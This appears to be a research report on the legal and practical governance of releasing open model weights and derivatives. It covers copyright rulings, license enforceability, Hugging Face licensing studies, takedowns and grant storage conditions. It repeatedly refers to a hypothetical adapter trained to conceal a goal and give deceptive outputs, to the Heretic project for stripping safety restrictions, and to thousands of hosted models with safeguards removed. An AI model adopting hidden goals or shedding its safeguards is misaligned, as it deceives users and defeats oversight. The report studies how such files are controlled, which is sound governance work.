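An English court and a German court reached opposite results within a week of each other. In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI*, decided on November 4, 2025, the photo agency argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the UK. The judge accepted that an intangible file could be an infringing article, but only if it stores or reproduces the works. Stable Diffusion didn't, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*. Exposing the weights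 to Getty's pictures during training wasn't enough.

On November 11 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. It held that a language model that has memorized song lyrics contains a reproduction of them, and that Germany's exception for text and data mining doesn't cover that reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). The court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025) and considered it unnecessary to decide how memorization works.

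The two rulings partly reflect different evidence. The Munich judges had seen lyrics come back out of the model in response to simple prompts, while the English judge found no stored works. But they also seem to disagree about what a copy is, and the disagreement has continued:

- **England.** The judge let Getty appeal in a later ruling, the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. The Court of Appeal hearing was scheduled for November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.
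- **Germany.** OpenAI's case is pending before a higher court in Munich, as the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* notes. On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court also ruled against the music generator Suno, which must pay damages, Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema*. The judges compared a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which still counts as a copy although it loses some detail, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).
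- **United States.** In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors' lawsuit over Llama, the court didn't analyze whether the weights were copies, as Taylor Wessing observes. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over a former legal-research rival, reported in Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The judges stressed that it wasn't a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

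In its May 2025 report on generative AI training, the US Copyright Office concluded that weights may count as copies of works that a model has substantially memorized. It also concluded that someone who copies such weights could infringe even if they had no part in the training.

That matters more for downloadable models than for hosted ones. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) suggests that damages could be greater for open models, because each new copy of the weights would be a new copy of the works. If Getty wins its appeal, the ruling might cover only downloaded weights, because a hosted model can stay on servers outside the UK, as Taylor Wessing (2026) points out.

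The GEMA ruling could act as a storage condition for universities in Germany. The court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on any infrastructure in the country, and a rights holder could seek a similar order against a university that stores a merged model. Such an order probably wouldn't cover the adapter alone. The power to demand deletion would belong to a songwriter or publisher, who has no particular reason to care whether the model is dangerous.

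### How a download becomes a contract

A contract requires an agreement, and US courts readily find one online. Most ask whether the user had reasonable notice of the terms and did something that showed acceptance. Clicking "I Accept" before downloading Llama from Meta easily meets that test. A license file stored with the weights in someone else's folder is much weaker evidence of agreement, because a person can download the whole folder without opening the file. Henderson and Lemley note that people often re-upload models with the license changed or missing.

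The student in the test case clicked to accept the license, so Meta has a contract with the student, but it may not have one with the university because few students have authority to bind their university.

The next difficulty is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law in the United States is state law. The Copyright Act cancels state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright, and courts disagree about how far this reaches:

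| Case | What happened | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) | A buyer broke the license packaged with a database | Contracts are not equivalent to copyright, because they need an agreement |
| *Genius v. Google* (2022) | A lyrics site that didn't own the lyrics tried to use its terms to stop copying | The claim was copyright under another name, so federal law overrode it |
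| *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) | A social network sued a firm that collected its users' public posts | The network's terms created a private copyright system that conflicted with the real one |

This rule also applies to material that copyright doesn't protect. Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, and letting a company restrict them through standard terms would defeat that purpose. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to treat model weights the same way.

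A ban on impersonating people or writing malicious code has a fair chance of surviving the rule, because it addresses a harm separate from copying. Henderson and Lemley consider naming rules and limits on copying or modification more vulnerable. By the same reasoning, AI2's ban on releasing high-risk derivatives also looks vulnerable, because control over distribution is one of the main rights copyright gives an owner. Contract law is therefore more reliable for the safety rules that copyright law handles badly, and least reliable for a ban on onward release.

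Courts that follow *ProCD* would probably enforce all of these terms. Meta's license sends disputes to California, where the law is particularly uncertain. Henderson and Lemley say only that the federal appeals court there has "perhaps" rejected *ProCD*, and the *X Corp.* ruling came from a lower court in the same state.

The judge in *X Corp.* distinguished standard terms imposed on millions of people from a contract that two sophisticated parties negotiate. A developer that wanted a reliable ban on release would therefore do better to ask the university's research office to sign a contract than to rely on a student clicking to accept the license.

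Meta would get little help from other laws if a researcher broke its rule against removing safety measures. US law prohibits circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that fine-tuning a model to get around its guardrails isn't circumvention. The federal anti-hacking statute doesn't seem to apply either. Since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), it hasn't covered people who misuse something they were allowed to access, and Meta gives its users the entire model.

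### People who never agreed

A contract binds only its parties, a principle lawyers call privity, whereas copyright binds everyone. If Meta has only a contract, a person who gets Llama's weights from a friend and has never seen the license may have no obligation to Meta. That person would still need permission to copy the weights if Meta has a copyright in them.

Flow-down clauses are meant to fix this with a chain of agreements. Suppose the student builds on an older Gemma model and shares the result with a colleague. Google requires the student to pass on the use restrictions in an enforceable agreement, in which the colleague makes a promise to the student. If the student forgets to do this, Google can sue the student, but the colleague hasn't agreed to the restrictions.

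Google's right to enforce the terms against the colleague is less certain, even when the student does everything correctly. An outsider can generally enforce a contract only if its parties intended to give the outsider that right, so the agreement should name Google. This also partly answers the critic who couldn't tell who might sue under the OpenRAIL-M license. The company that shared the improved model could sue the user who broke its terms. BigScience and the victim of the harassment would each have to show either a direct agreement with the user or that the contract was intended to give them a right to enforce it.

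The chain also depends on people who have little reason to enforce it. A doctoral student is unlikely to hire a lawyer when someone in another country misuses their model. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes the lack of downstream enforceability as the core limitation of responsible AI licenses.

Meta has each user accept the license directly, which avoids the chain but still requires every user to have notice of the terms. Most people who want to run the student's adapter will have downloaded Llama 3.3 from an official page and clicked to accept the license. Someone who got Llama from an unofficial copy may not have accepted it.

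### What a court could order, and against whom

Meta can end the license without going to court, but this doesn't disable anything. The other remedies need more:

| Remedy | What the developer needs | What happens to the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | A breach of the license | The student loses permission to use the base model |
| Takedown notice | A good-faith claim of copyright infringement | The website usually removes it, but downloaded copies remain |
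| Injunction | A judge who agrees that money would not be enough | The student must take it down or delete it |
| Damages | Proof of loss, or a registered copyright | Nothing, since the student only pays money |

A takedown notice is the easiest way to get a file off a public site, because the site's operator removes the file before any court has decided whether the copyright exists. Meta used such notices against early copies of Llama. The person who posted the file can send a counter-notice, and the developer then has to sue to keep the file down.

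A copyright lawsuit would require Meta to address whether copyright protects Llama's weights. US developers must normally apply to register a work before they sue over it, so Meta would have to ask the Copyright Office to register the weights. The Office's views on machine-made works suggest that it might refuse. Meta could still sue after a refusal, but it would start at a disadvantage.

Damages for breach of contract compensate for a loss, which Meta would have trouble showing because it gives Llama away. It might claim harm to its reputation, but it would struggle to put a figure on that. An injunction would be more useful to Meta, though the Llama license doesn't clearly require a researcher to withdraw an adapter after a breach.

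In a contract claim, the obvious defendant is the student, who accepted the license but probably couldn't pay damages. Meta could also sue the university if someone with authority to bind it had accepted the license. In a copyright case, an employer is generally liable for what employees do as part of their work, which would cover a paid research assistant more clearly than a student on a scholarship. A professor who directed the upload could also be a defendant.

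State universities in the US have a further defense. Sovereign immunity generally prevents private parties from suing a state for damages in federal court, and courts usually treat a state university as part of the state. Only federal courts hear copyright cases, so a copyright owner can't sue in a state court instead. Congress passed a law in 1990 to remove this immunity for copyright claims, but the Supreme Court held in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020) that the law exceeded Congress's power.

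Despite this immunity, a developer can ask a federal court to order university officials to stop an ongoing infringement, and it can sue the student or professor personally. Many states also allow contract claims against their universities, though often only in particular courts. Private universities do not have this immunity.

### The student's upload and a stranger's copy

Suppose the student posts the concealed-goal adapter without mentioning that its outputs are deceptive. This probably breaks the duty in Meta's policy to disclose known dangers. Meta's contract claim is reasonably good, because the student clicked to accept the license and the duty concerns safety more than copying. But Meta has lost nothing it could easily measure, so it would probably just send a letter ending the license. To win on copyright, Meta would have to show that it has a copyright in the weights, that the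 adapter is a derivative work and that the disclosure duty is a condition of the license, all of which are doubtful.

A stranger might download the adapter and post it on another site under a new name, with no license or warning. Copying the file doesn't require Llama, so the stranger may never have accepted Meta's terms. In that case, Meta has no contract to enforce against them and only a doubtful copyright claim. Meta would have a somewhat stronger case if the stranger had posted a merged model.

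The student isn't in a better position. Meta's license leaves ownership of the adapter to the student, but an automated process also produced the adapter's numbers, so there may be nothing to own. Requiring people to accept terms before downloading would have supported a contract claim against this stranger, but not against the next person to receive the file. The student's clearest copyright is in the description on the original download page, which a person wrote. If that description included a proper warning, a stranger who copied the warning without permission might infringe, but could fix the problem by deleting it and leaving the adapter online.

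## How licensors and researchers have behaved in practice

Licensors seem to have rarely enforced model licenses, and most people who reuse models skip at least some of the paperwork. Prominent university groups took more care in 2023, when Meta's license clearly restricted what they could share. In the best-known dispute over a harmful derivative, the website that hosted the model cut off access, and the developer of the base model played no visible part.

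### LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

Meta released the first LLaMA on much stricter terms than any later Llama. From February 24, 2023, it offered four models, with 7 to 65 billion weights, to people at research institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organizations. They had to apply and agree to a noncommercial license, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta approved applicants case by case, CyberScoop reported. The approval requirement limited who could have the models, and Meta could check eligibility before sharing them.

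The arrangement lasted about a week before someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single website can withdraw it. Someone also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page to add the torrent link there. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta that its vetting seemed to have been minimal and that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a release from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

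Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. In a notice dated March 20, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the weights. OpSec Online, the contractor that signed the notice, added that most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. GitHub couldn't remove the torrents. Meta based the notice on copyright and didn't mention the license agreement, which people who got LLaMA from a torrent had never accepted.

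On March 13, while copies of LLaMA were spreading, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-and-answer examples. The team published the examples and the training method but withheld the weights. The announcement, Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), says the team had asked Meta for guidance on releasing them.

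A month later the group released a difference file instead of the full model. The upload history of Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023) dates the file to April 13. Under the instructions in Tatsu Lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B*, the user first gets Meta's weights and then runs a script that combines them with the difference file. The European Open Source AI Index attributes this format to Alpaca's origin in LLaMA. The team that built Vicuna, a chatbot from Berkeley and several other universities, did the same that spring and said it was complying with the LLaMA license.

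So the license shaped how academics released their work. These groups had reasons to comply that an anonymous 4chan user didn't have. They published under their own names, so Meta could find them, and they presumably wanted access to Meta's next model. Compliance also took little work, because researchers could make a difference file with one subtraction and publish it without redistributing LLaMA.

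But the difference-file format probably stopped very few people from using the models. An approved researcher could add the file to the official weights, and anyone else could add it to the leaked ones. Withholding Alpaca's weights hadn't limited access much either, because the data and the recipe were public and training cost only a few hundred dollars. Other developers used them to recreate the model, as Manson recorded in online notes. One recreation, alpaca.cpp, used low-rank adaptation, as the student's adapter had.

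The difference file protected Meta's interest in its own weights. It wasn't meant to limit who could run Alpaca, and it couldn't have done so after those weights leaked. The student's adapter doesn't limit who can run the adapted model either, since almost anyone can get Llama 3.3 by clicking to accept the license.

### How often a license survives retraining

Alpaca and Vicuna were famous and closely watched, but several research groups have since measured what happens to licenses in ordinary reuse. Most of them compare license tags, the labels uploaders choose for their models on Hugging Face. A tag records what the uploader declared, which may differ from what the license requires and from how people use the model.

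Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and traced which ones descended from which. Among 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a fine-tuned child, the license changed in 15.0%. Many of those changes are lawful, since a permissive license generally lets people add their own terms, but the changes were mostly from restrictive licenses toward permissive or open-source ones. For example, when a derivative of a Gemma model changed license, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which includes Google's use restrictions.

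Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. They may be right, but carelessness would produce much the same pattern, and tags don't show which explanation is correct.

A 2026 study looked more closely at how people made each derivative. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, ran eight automated rules over 908,449 Hugging Face models with a recorded parent or child. They found at least one licensing problem in 55.5% of them. Usually the tag was missing or inconsistent, but 13.2% of the models had lost restrictive terms that applied to an ancestor, as when someone relabels a Llama 3 derivative as Apache 2.0. The problems varied with the method:

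| How people made the new model | Parents without a license tag | Children without a license tag | Restrictive license replaced by a permissive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 4.5% | 56.7% | 1.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 10.2% | 25.9% | 8.1% |
| Merging several models | 35.9% | 62.5% | 3.0% |
| Quantization (storing weights less precisely) | 22.0% | 29.7% | 4.1% |

People who upload adapters seldom claim a more generous license than they received, and more than half of the time they declare no license. Han and colleagues think that people who fine-tune a whole model may wrongly assume that they have made something independent and can license it as they like. Adapters may lack a declared license because training software apparently writes the model card and many uploaders never fill in the rest. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30% of derivative models have a card containing words such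 as "automatically generated". These markers appeared on fine-tuned models and adapters but not on merged or quantized models.

The same study found that a child model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. Warnings such as the one Meta's policy requires from the student could therefore easily disappear if somebody later builds on the adapter.

A missing tag doesn't prove that an uploader broke a license, because an uploader can meet all of Meta's labeling rules and still leave the tag blank. Uploaders also tag models with licenses whose terms they haven't met. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked the files of 4,077 models tagged with the permissive licenses MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. Only 4.2% included the full license text that these licenses require, and only 3.2% included both the text and a copyright notice.

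Large organizations did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed verified organizations on Hugging Face, seven had both items, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the study. Jewitt and colleagues attribute the gap to the design of the two sites. GitHub users expect to find a license file among a project's files, while on Hugging Face the license is mainly an entry on the model's page. If they are right, missing notices on a model organism probably reflect the site's conventions more than its maker's views on licenses.

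### From models to applications

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers software that uses models, so its figures aren't evidence about retrained models. The researchers searched GitHub for programs that load any of 9,112 popular Hugging Face models, parsing the code to exclude mentions in comments. They then compared each program's license with the model's. By their rules, 35.5% of 362,424 links between models and programs broke the model's license. In 84.9% of these violations, a program under a permissive license used a model under an AI-specific one such as Llama's.

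The result depends heavily on the compatibility rules. When the team applied a European Commission table to the same links, the rate was 3.2%, and with a table from earlier academic work it was 1.1%. Jewitt and colleagues reasonably argue that the older tables overlook a common duty in AI licenses to pass on the original terms even when the program's own code has a different license. But a program can also fetch Llama from Meta's page each time it starts, in which case the programmer may not have distributed Llama to anyone. The true rate of breach is probably between these figures.

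*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), a study by the same team, followed 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset to a model and then to an application. It found that AI-specific licenses survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. One example is StarCoder, a code-writing model whose license forbids certain uses. Of 321 applications that use it and declare a license, 314 don't carry its license category forward. The team concludes that "a restrictive license is not enforcement". Permissive licenses survived the whole chain in 95.1% of cases, though this partly reflects how many programmers choose a permissive license anyway.

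None of these studies separates university researchers from companies and hobbyists. The two 2026 studies by the Queen's University team also leave out most models on Hugging Face. They include only models that declare their training data, which 7.1% do, and that the team could confirm were used in an application, so they would rarely include a little-known model organism.

### How common use restrictions became

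Developers adopted licenses with use restrictions quickly, at least at first. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) counted 209 Hugging Face repositories under Responsible AI Licenses in September 2022. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24.0% of the 174,163 repositories that had any license. Image generators were the largest group, because many people built on Stable Diffusion, which used such a license. Many of those derivatives seem to have kept at least the license tag.

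The team also interviewed four researchers and developers who had released models or software under these licenses. They said they wanted to share their work openly but worried about how it would be used. One said that licensing was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the project lacked. The interviewees were experienced and had prominent projects, so a doctoral student is unlikely to find licensing easier.

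In a follow-up, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a license. They put the share with use restrictions at 12.1%. If that is a share of the licensed models, it amounts to about 79,000 models, nearly double the earlier number, although the proportion had halved. The share also depends on how researchers classify licenses. At about the same time, the 2025 audit by Jewitt and colleagues placed 19.0% of licensed models in its AI-specific category.

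*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models whose licenses include acceptable use policies made up a growing share of downloads, while the share under licenses that allow any use shrank. A few heavily used families, such as Llama and Gemma, could explain this even while most new uploads had permissive licenses. The study predates Google's and Meta's 2026 decisions to release new models under Apache 2.0.

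Hardly anyone can tell whether users obey the restrictions in model licenses. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking adherence as severely lacking. A scanner can find a program that uses a restricted model, but it can't easily detect whether somebody uses that program to harass people. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* adds that developers of open models often have no practical way to monitor how others use them, unlike companies that run their models on their own servers.

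Researchers may not know that a model has a usage policy. Alibaba has announced one for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the license terms mention it. The Tübingen team used a Qwen model for its model organism, and Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026.

### What researchers do with hazardous models

Individual releases by safety researchers vary a good deal. The names of two published Llama organisms described earlier begin with "llama_70b" and "Llama-3.3-70B", so their makers followed Meta's naming rule or came close to it. The rule did little to help anyone trace the second model, because its Featherless listing named no developer.

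Some researchers avoid the duties that licenses attach to distributing model derivatives by publishing no weights. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a paper on classifiers that try to read from a model's internal state whether a statement is true, lists the license of every model it used. Its release contains code and summary results but no weights or adapters, so other groups have to reproduce any trained files themselves.

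The paper's list also shows that license terms can differ within a model family, so even a careful person could easily make a mistake. The 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 are under Apache 2.0, while the 3-billion version has a separate license for noncommercial research. The code for Gemma 2 is under Apache 2.0, but the weights are under Google's own terms. The paper warns readers not to apply one model family's obligations to adapters from another.

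A third option is to release the weights behind a gate, where people have to request access before downloading. frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, a model that imitates 4chan posts, is released this way. The uploader requires contact details and grants access case by case, only to researchers, institutions and safety teams whose legitimacy the uploader can verify. The uploader chose to add the gate, which is not required by Apache 2.0, the license on most sizes of Qwen 2.5.

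Gating restores some of the control Meta had over access to the first LLaMA. It also has the same weakness, since one careless or dishonest recipient can defeat it by leaking the model. The risk may be smaller for an obscure model organism than it was for LLaMA, because fewer people would bother to leak it.

### When a licensor has objected

The closest known case to a dispute over a safety-related derivative involves Heretic, a free-software project for removing safety restrictions from models. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that by May 2026, Meta had sent the project a legal notice and Heretic had withdrawn all its Llama derivatives from the sites where it stored weights. A contractor sent the notice for Meta, as one had in 2023. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* treats the dispute as one about intellectual property, although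 Meta's policies since Llama 3.2 also ban removing safety measures.

The evidence is thin, because Techyon's account reposts a Reddit discussion and Meta's letter doesn't seem to be public. If the accounts are accurate, Meta got the models taken down with an email, without having to prove that it owned a copyright or that Heretic had broken a promise. A small project has little reason to contest a doubtful legal claim from a company of Meta's size.

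A university group that removed the refusals from Llama 3.3 for a study would produce much the same kind of file as Heretic, which isn't an academic project. A model that conceals a goal looks much less like those files, so the student in the test case has less reason to worry.

General web searches on Meta's notices, GitHub takedowns and license enforcement found no case in which a licensor acted against a university researcher over a safety-related derivative. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because the searches weren't aimed at academics and most disputes would leave few traces. GitHub publishes the takedown notices it receives, but an email sent directly to a professor or a university lawyer wouldn't appear there, and a researcher who deleted a model might never mention the reason.

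Meta will also probably bring few cases. It wants researchers to use Llama, its staff are unlikely to notice one adapter among hundreds of thousands of models, and a public fight with a safety researcher would look bad. This is only a guess about motives, and Meta could change its mind.

### When the hosting site acts instead

Hosting sites have their own rules and can remove a model whatever its license allows. The clearest example is GPT-4chan. In 2022 the researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on three and a half years of posts from 4chan's /pol/ board, which is notorious for racism (PromptLayer, *GPT-4chan*). His bots then used the model to write more than 30,000 posts on the board in a few days, according to The Gradient. Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face.

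EleutherAI, the research group that developed GPT-J, had released it under Apache 2.0 and so had no use policy to enforce. The decisions about GPT-4chan were made by Hugging Face, which at first left the weights up on the condition that the model card warned about the problems, but switched off the feature that let visitors try the model in a browser. In comments quoted by the AI Incident Database, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued that the field could learn from testing such a model. Supporters pointed out that GPT-4chan scored slightly better than some ordinary models on a test of truthfulness.

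Critics wanted more control over access to GPT-4chan. The Algorithmic Bridge reported one proposal, borrowed from medical research, that would require researchers to register, describe their planned study and sign an agreement on how they would use the model. In the Hugging Face discussion of *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, a supporter of controlled access cited medical data collections that work this way, one of which also requires a course in research ethics. Kilcher asked for a concrete example of harm that people couldn't already cause with an older model or a list of swear words.

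Hugging Face then blocked all downloads. It also rushed out a first version of the gating feature that uploaders such as frzr-labs now use. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, according to The Next Web. Delangue called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said Hugging Face would probably have discouraged it if Kilcher had asked.

Hugging Face could act faster than a licensor because it controlled the download page and didn't need to prove a breach of contract or a copyright. But it had no more power than a licensor over copies on other people's machines. Even an uploader who deletes a model within hours can be too late to stop copies from spreading. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers deleted WizardLM 2 on the day they released it because they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because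 It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

Whether a site intervenes also depends on someone bringing the model to its attention. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July it had hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safety restrictions had been removed, and many were still available. Kilcher's model had drawn attention through a video and thousands of offensive posts. The student's adapter, with a dry description and a few dozen downloads, would probably stay up unless somebody complained.

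## Conditions in philanthropic and government research grants

Unlike Meta and Hugging Face, research funders usually read about a project before training begins. A funder can therefore ask the student's team where it will store the adapter and who may have a copy, and refuse to pay until it gets a good answer. Some funders ask such questions, but standard government agreements in the UK and the US deal mainly with money, ownership and records, and seldom restrict the release of a model. Funders also lose most of their influence when the award ends.

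### When a proposal becomes a promise

A funder can set conditions in its call for proposals or in the signed agreement, and applicants can make commitments in their own plans. The signed agreement determines which of these bind the recipient.

A funder can reject applicants who ignore the selection criteria in its call for proposals, but it generally can't enforce those criteria against the winner unless the grant agreement adopts them. The UK government's model *Grant Funding Agreement* (2025), a template for its departments, has an optional line that lists the "Grant Award Criteria" among the agreement's documents. Some funders seek a commitment before they choose a winner. The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence and security grand challenge AI security call for proposals 2024* (2024) required organizations to confirm when they applied that they accepted the institute's terms, which they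 had to request by email.

An applicant's plan becomes binding if the grant agreement incorporates it. The *Grant Funding Agreement* that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) uses for AI alignment grants includes the application as an annex. The *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder, includes it in a schedule. An award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) likewise includes the proposal named in the award notice. So if a team writes in its application that it will keep the weights on an encrypted server, that commitment can become a contractual duty even though the funder didn't ask for it.

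The duty may be weak, because DSIT and ARIA both rank the application below their standard terms and the description of the funded work when the documents conflict. A storage plan would be more binding in that description, since DSIT doesn't let recipients change the funded activities on their own initiative and ARIA requires them to get its written agreement first. If the plan appears only in the application, the funder would have to argue that it was a promise and not just background.

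Both funders can also act if an application contained materially misleading information. A team could lose its grant on that ground if it never intended to follow its storage plan, but probably not if it meant what it wrote and later became careless.

### The AI Safety Fund's questions about sensitive results

The AI Safety Fund asked applicants about storage and release. The fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from AI developers and philanthropies, according to *AI Safety Fund* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

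The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (November 2024) invited proposals on AI and cybersecurity, offering roughly $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year, such as measuring whether leading models can find and exploit new security flaws. That work can produce attack methods that others could reuse, so the fund had good reason to ask how researchers would handle them.

Under ethics, applicants had to explain how they would handle and secure sensitive data and results, and who would have access, "throughout the project lifecycle". They also needed a procedure for recognizing and managing security-sensitive findings, including unexpected ones. Under accessibility, the fund preferred open-source licensing but accepted limited access if the applicant could justify it by a risk of harm or a threat to privacy. Reviewers assessed how well each proposal balanced openness against security.

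None of the Llama, Gemma or ImpACT licenses covers both storage and release in this way. The fund also asked applicants about what they planned to make, whereas AI2's risk classes depend on the starting model.

Under these questions, a team must justify restricting access but doesn't have to make a separate case for publishing, although its ethics answer should cover the possible consequences. That default suits most research but is less suitable for a model deliberately made dangerous. It is also unclear whether "project lifecycle" covers the years after the project, when the model file may still be on a disk.

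The grant agreement determines how firmly the answers bound the recipients. Applicants had to read a template of the agreement and confirm that they could sign it. The AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), a call issued a month later, had the same requirement. The fund could enforce the storage plan if the signed agreement incorporated the proposal. If the agreement only required recipients to spend the money on the described research, the plan was closer to a statement of intent.

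Relying on a promise to a funder has another weakness: if the grant's administrator closes and nobody takes over its rights under existing agreements, a university may have nobody left to answer to. The Meridian Institute, which ran the fund at first, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published that December, lists more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients, including the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign for work on the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that use computers.

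Funders that support the same program can also set different terms. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that contributed to the AI Safety Fund, also belongs to the coalition behind the Alignment Project, the UK-led program for which DSIT wrote its agreement. DSIT warns that its agreement applies only to projects it funds itself, and that other coalition members may use different terms. A university funded by Schmidt Sciences or Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) therefore has to check the agreement for that particular award.

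### What the Alignment Project agreement covers

The student's project concerns models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, so it would fit the Alignment Project well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the program in July 2025. By August 2026, the program had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects and closed to applications, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

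AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for the first round of assessment: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. None of them concerns how a team will store a hazardous model or decide whether to release it. The actionability criterion favors proposals that explain how the team will disseminate its findings. But AISI assigned a researcher to help each shortlisted applicant refine the full proposal, so individual teams may have discussed storage and release.

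DSIT's agreement contains no general requirement to get approval before publishing. It allows the grant to cover the cost of publishing research, and requires publicity material to name the program and carry the department's logo. AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that any restrictions on publication would depend on the funding source and the type of project, so the terms of an individual award could include a restriction.

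The agreement's confidentiality clause probably wouldn't stop the student from posting the adapter. It defines confidential information broadly enough to include anything the parties develop during the project, but recipients only have to keep secret the information "belonging to the Authority", which means the department. The researchers' results belong to their university.

The university owns the rights in all material it produces during the funding period, which includes any adapter. DSIT receives a permanent, worldwide license to copy, publish and sublicense that material in support of other projects. If the team gave DSIT a copy of the adapter and then decided to keep it private, DSIT might still be able to publish it. The license doesn't override Meta's terms for Llama, because the university can't grant rights it never had.

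The rules on assets are harder to apply. Assets include those that a recipient develops with the grant, and the recipient needs written consent before disposing of an asset, transferring it or changing its use. These rules more likely concern equipment, because the agreement deals with intellectual property separately, though read literally they might cover an adapter. It is also hard to call an upload a transfer, since the university keeps its own copy.

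The model *Grant Funding Agreement* requires recipients to keep a register of equipment above a certain cost, showing where each item is and who received it if they gave it away. Such a record would be useful for hazardous model weights, but departments designed it for physical equipment such as microscopes.

DSIT doesn't set a security standard for models. According to AISI, applicants could ask for dedicated computing hardware if they needed it for security or safety, but they didn't have to. The closest thing to a rule about leaks is a duty to tell the department immediately about any event that could damage its reputation or the project's, which would surely include the theft of a dangerous model.

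Under a more specific option in the model agreement, a department can require recipients to report security incidents that affect project data, help limit the damage and restore security. Even this option applies only after an incident, and doesn't require the university to encrypt the weights or limit who can open them beforehand.

DSIT's agreement lasts only as long as the funding period and has no general survival clause (a term listing which duties continue afterwards). The department can audit the recipient for seven years after the agreement ends. The recipient must keep financial records for seven years and follow the government's branding manual "at all times during and following the end of the Funding Period". The agreement does not explicitly regulate how a model is stored after the project.

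### ARIA's storage condition

ARIA's standard agreement requires recipients to store their results securely, keep them easy to retrieve, and keep records that let someone reconstruct the project's main decisions. "Results" includes all software, data and materials from the project, so the requirement covers an adapter and its intermediate versions. A recipient that breaks this rule is in default, and ARIA can suspend or end the grant.

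The clause appears under research ethics, next to rules about recording and analyzing data properly. It seems mainly meant to let other people check the work, but a file that is easy to retrieve may also be easy to steal. ARIA also doesn't define "securely". A password-protected university folder might be enough for most results but not for a model trained to attack computer networks. For projects costing more than £500,000, the standard reporting schedule calls for discussing code and data management at the planning stage, when ARIA and the researchers could agree on a more precise requirement.

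It is unclear whether the storage duty outlasts the award. ARIA lists many clauses that survive, including those on audits, confidentiality and intellectual property, but not the one on storage. The list isn't exhaustive, though, because any other clause survives if the agreement implies that it should. A university lawyer could cite the omission to argue that the duty ends with the award, and ARIA could reply that it makes little sense to require retrievable results only until the last day of the project. ARIA could settle the question by adding the storage clause to the list.

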